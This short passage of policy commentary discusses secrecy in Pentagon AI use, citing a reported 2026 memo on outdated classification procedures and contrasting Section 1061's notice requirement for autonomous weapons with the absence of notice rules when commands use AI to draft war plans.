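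Some of the secrecy probably comes from habit. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an October 2026 Pentagon memo blamed the department's outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction". Section 1061 offers a workable compromise for autonomous weapons by requiring an unclassified notice, with a classified annex where necessary. The fiscal 2026 act requires no such notice when a command starts using AI to draft its war plans.
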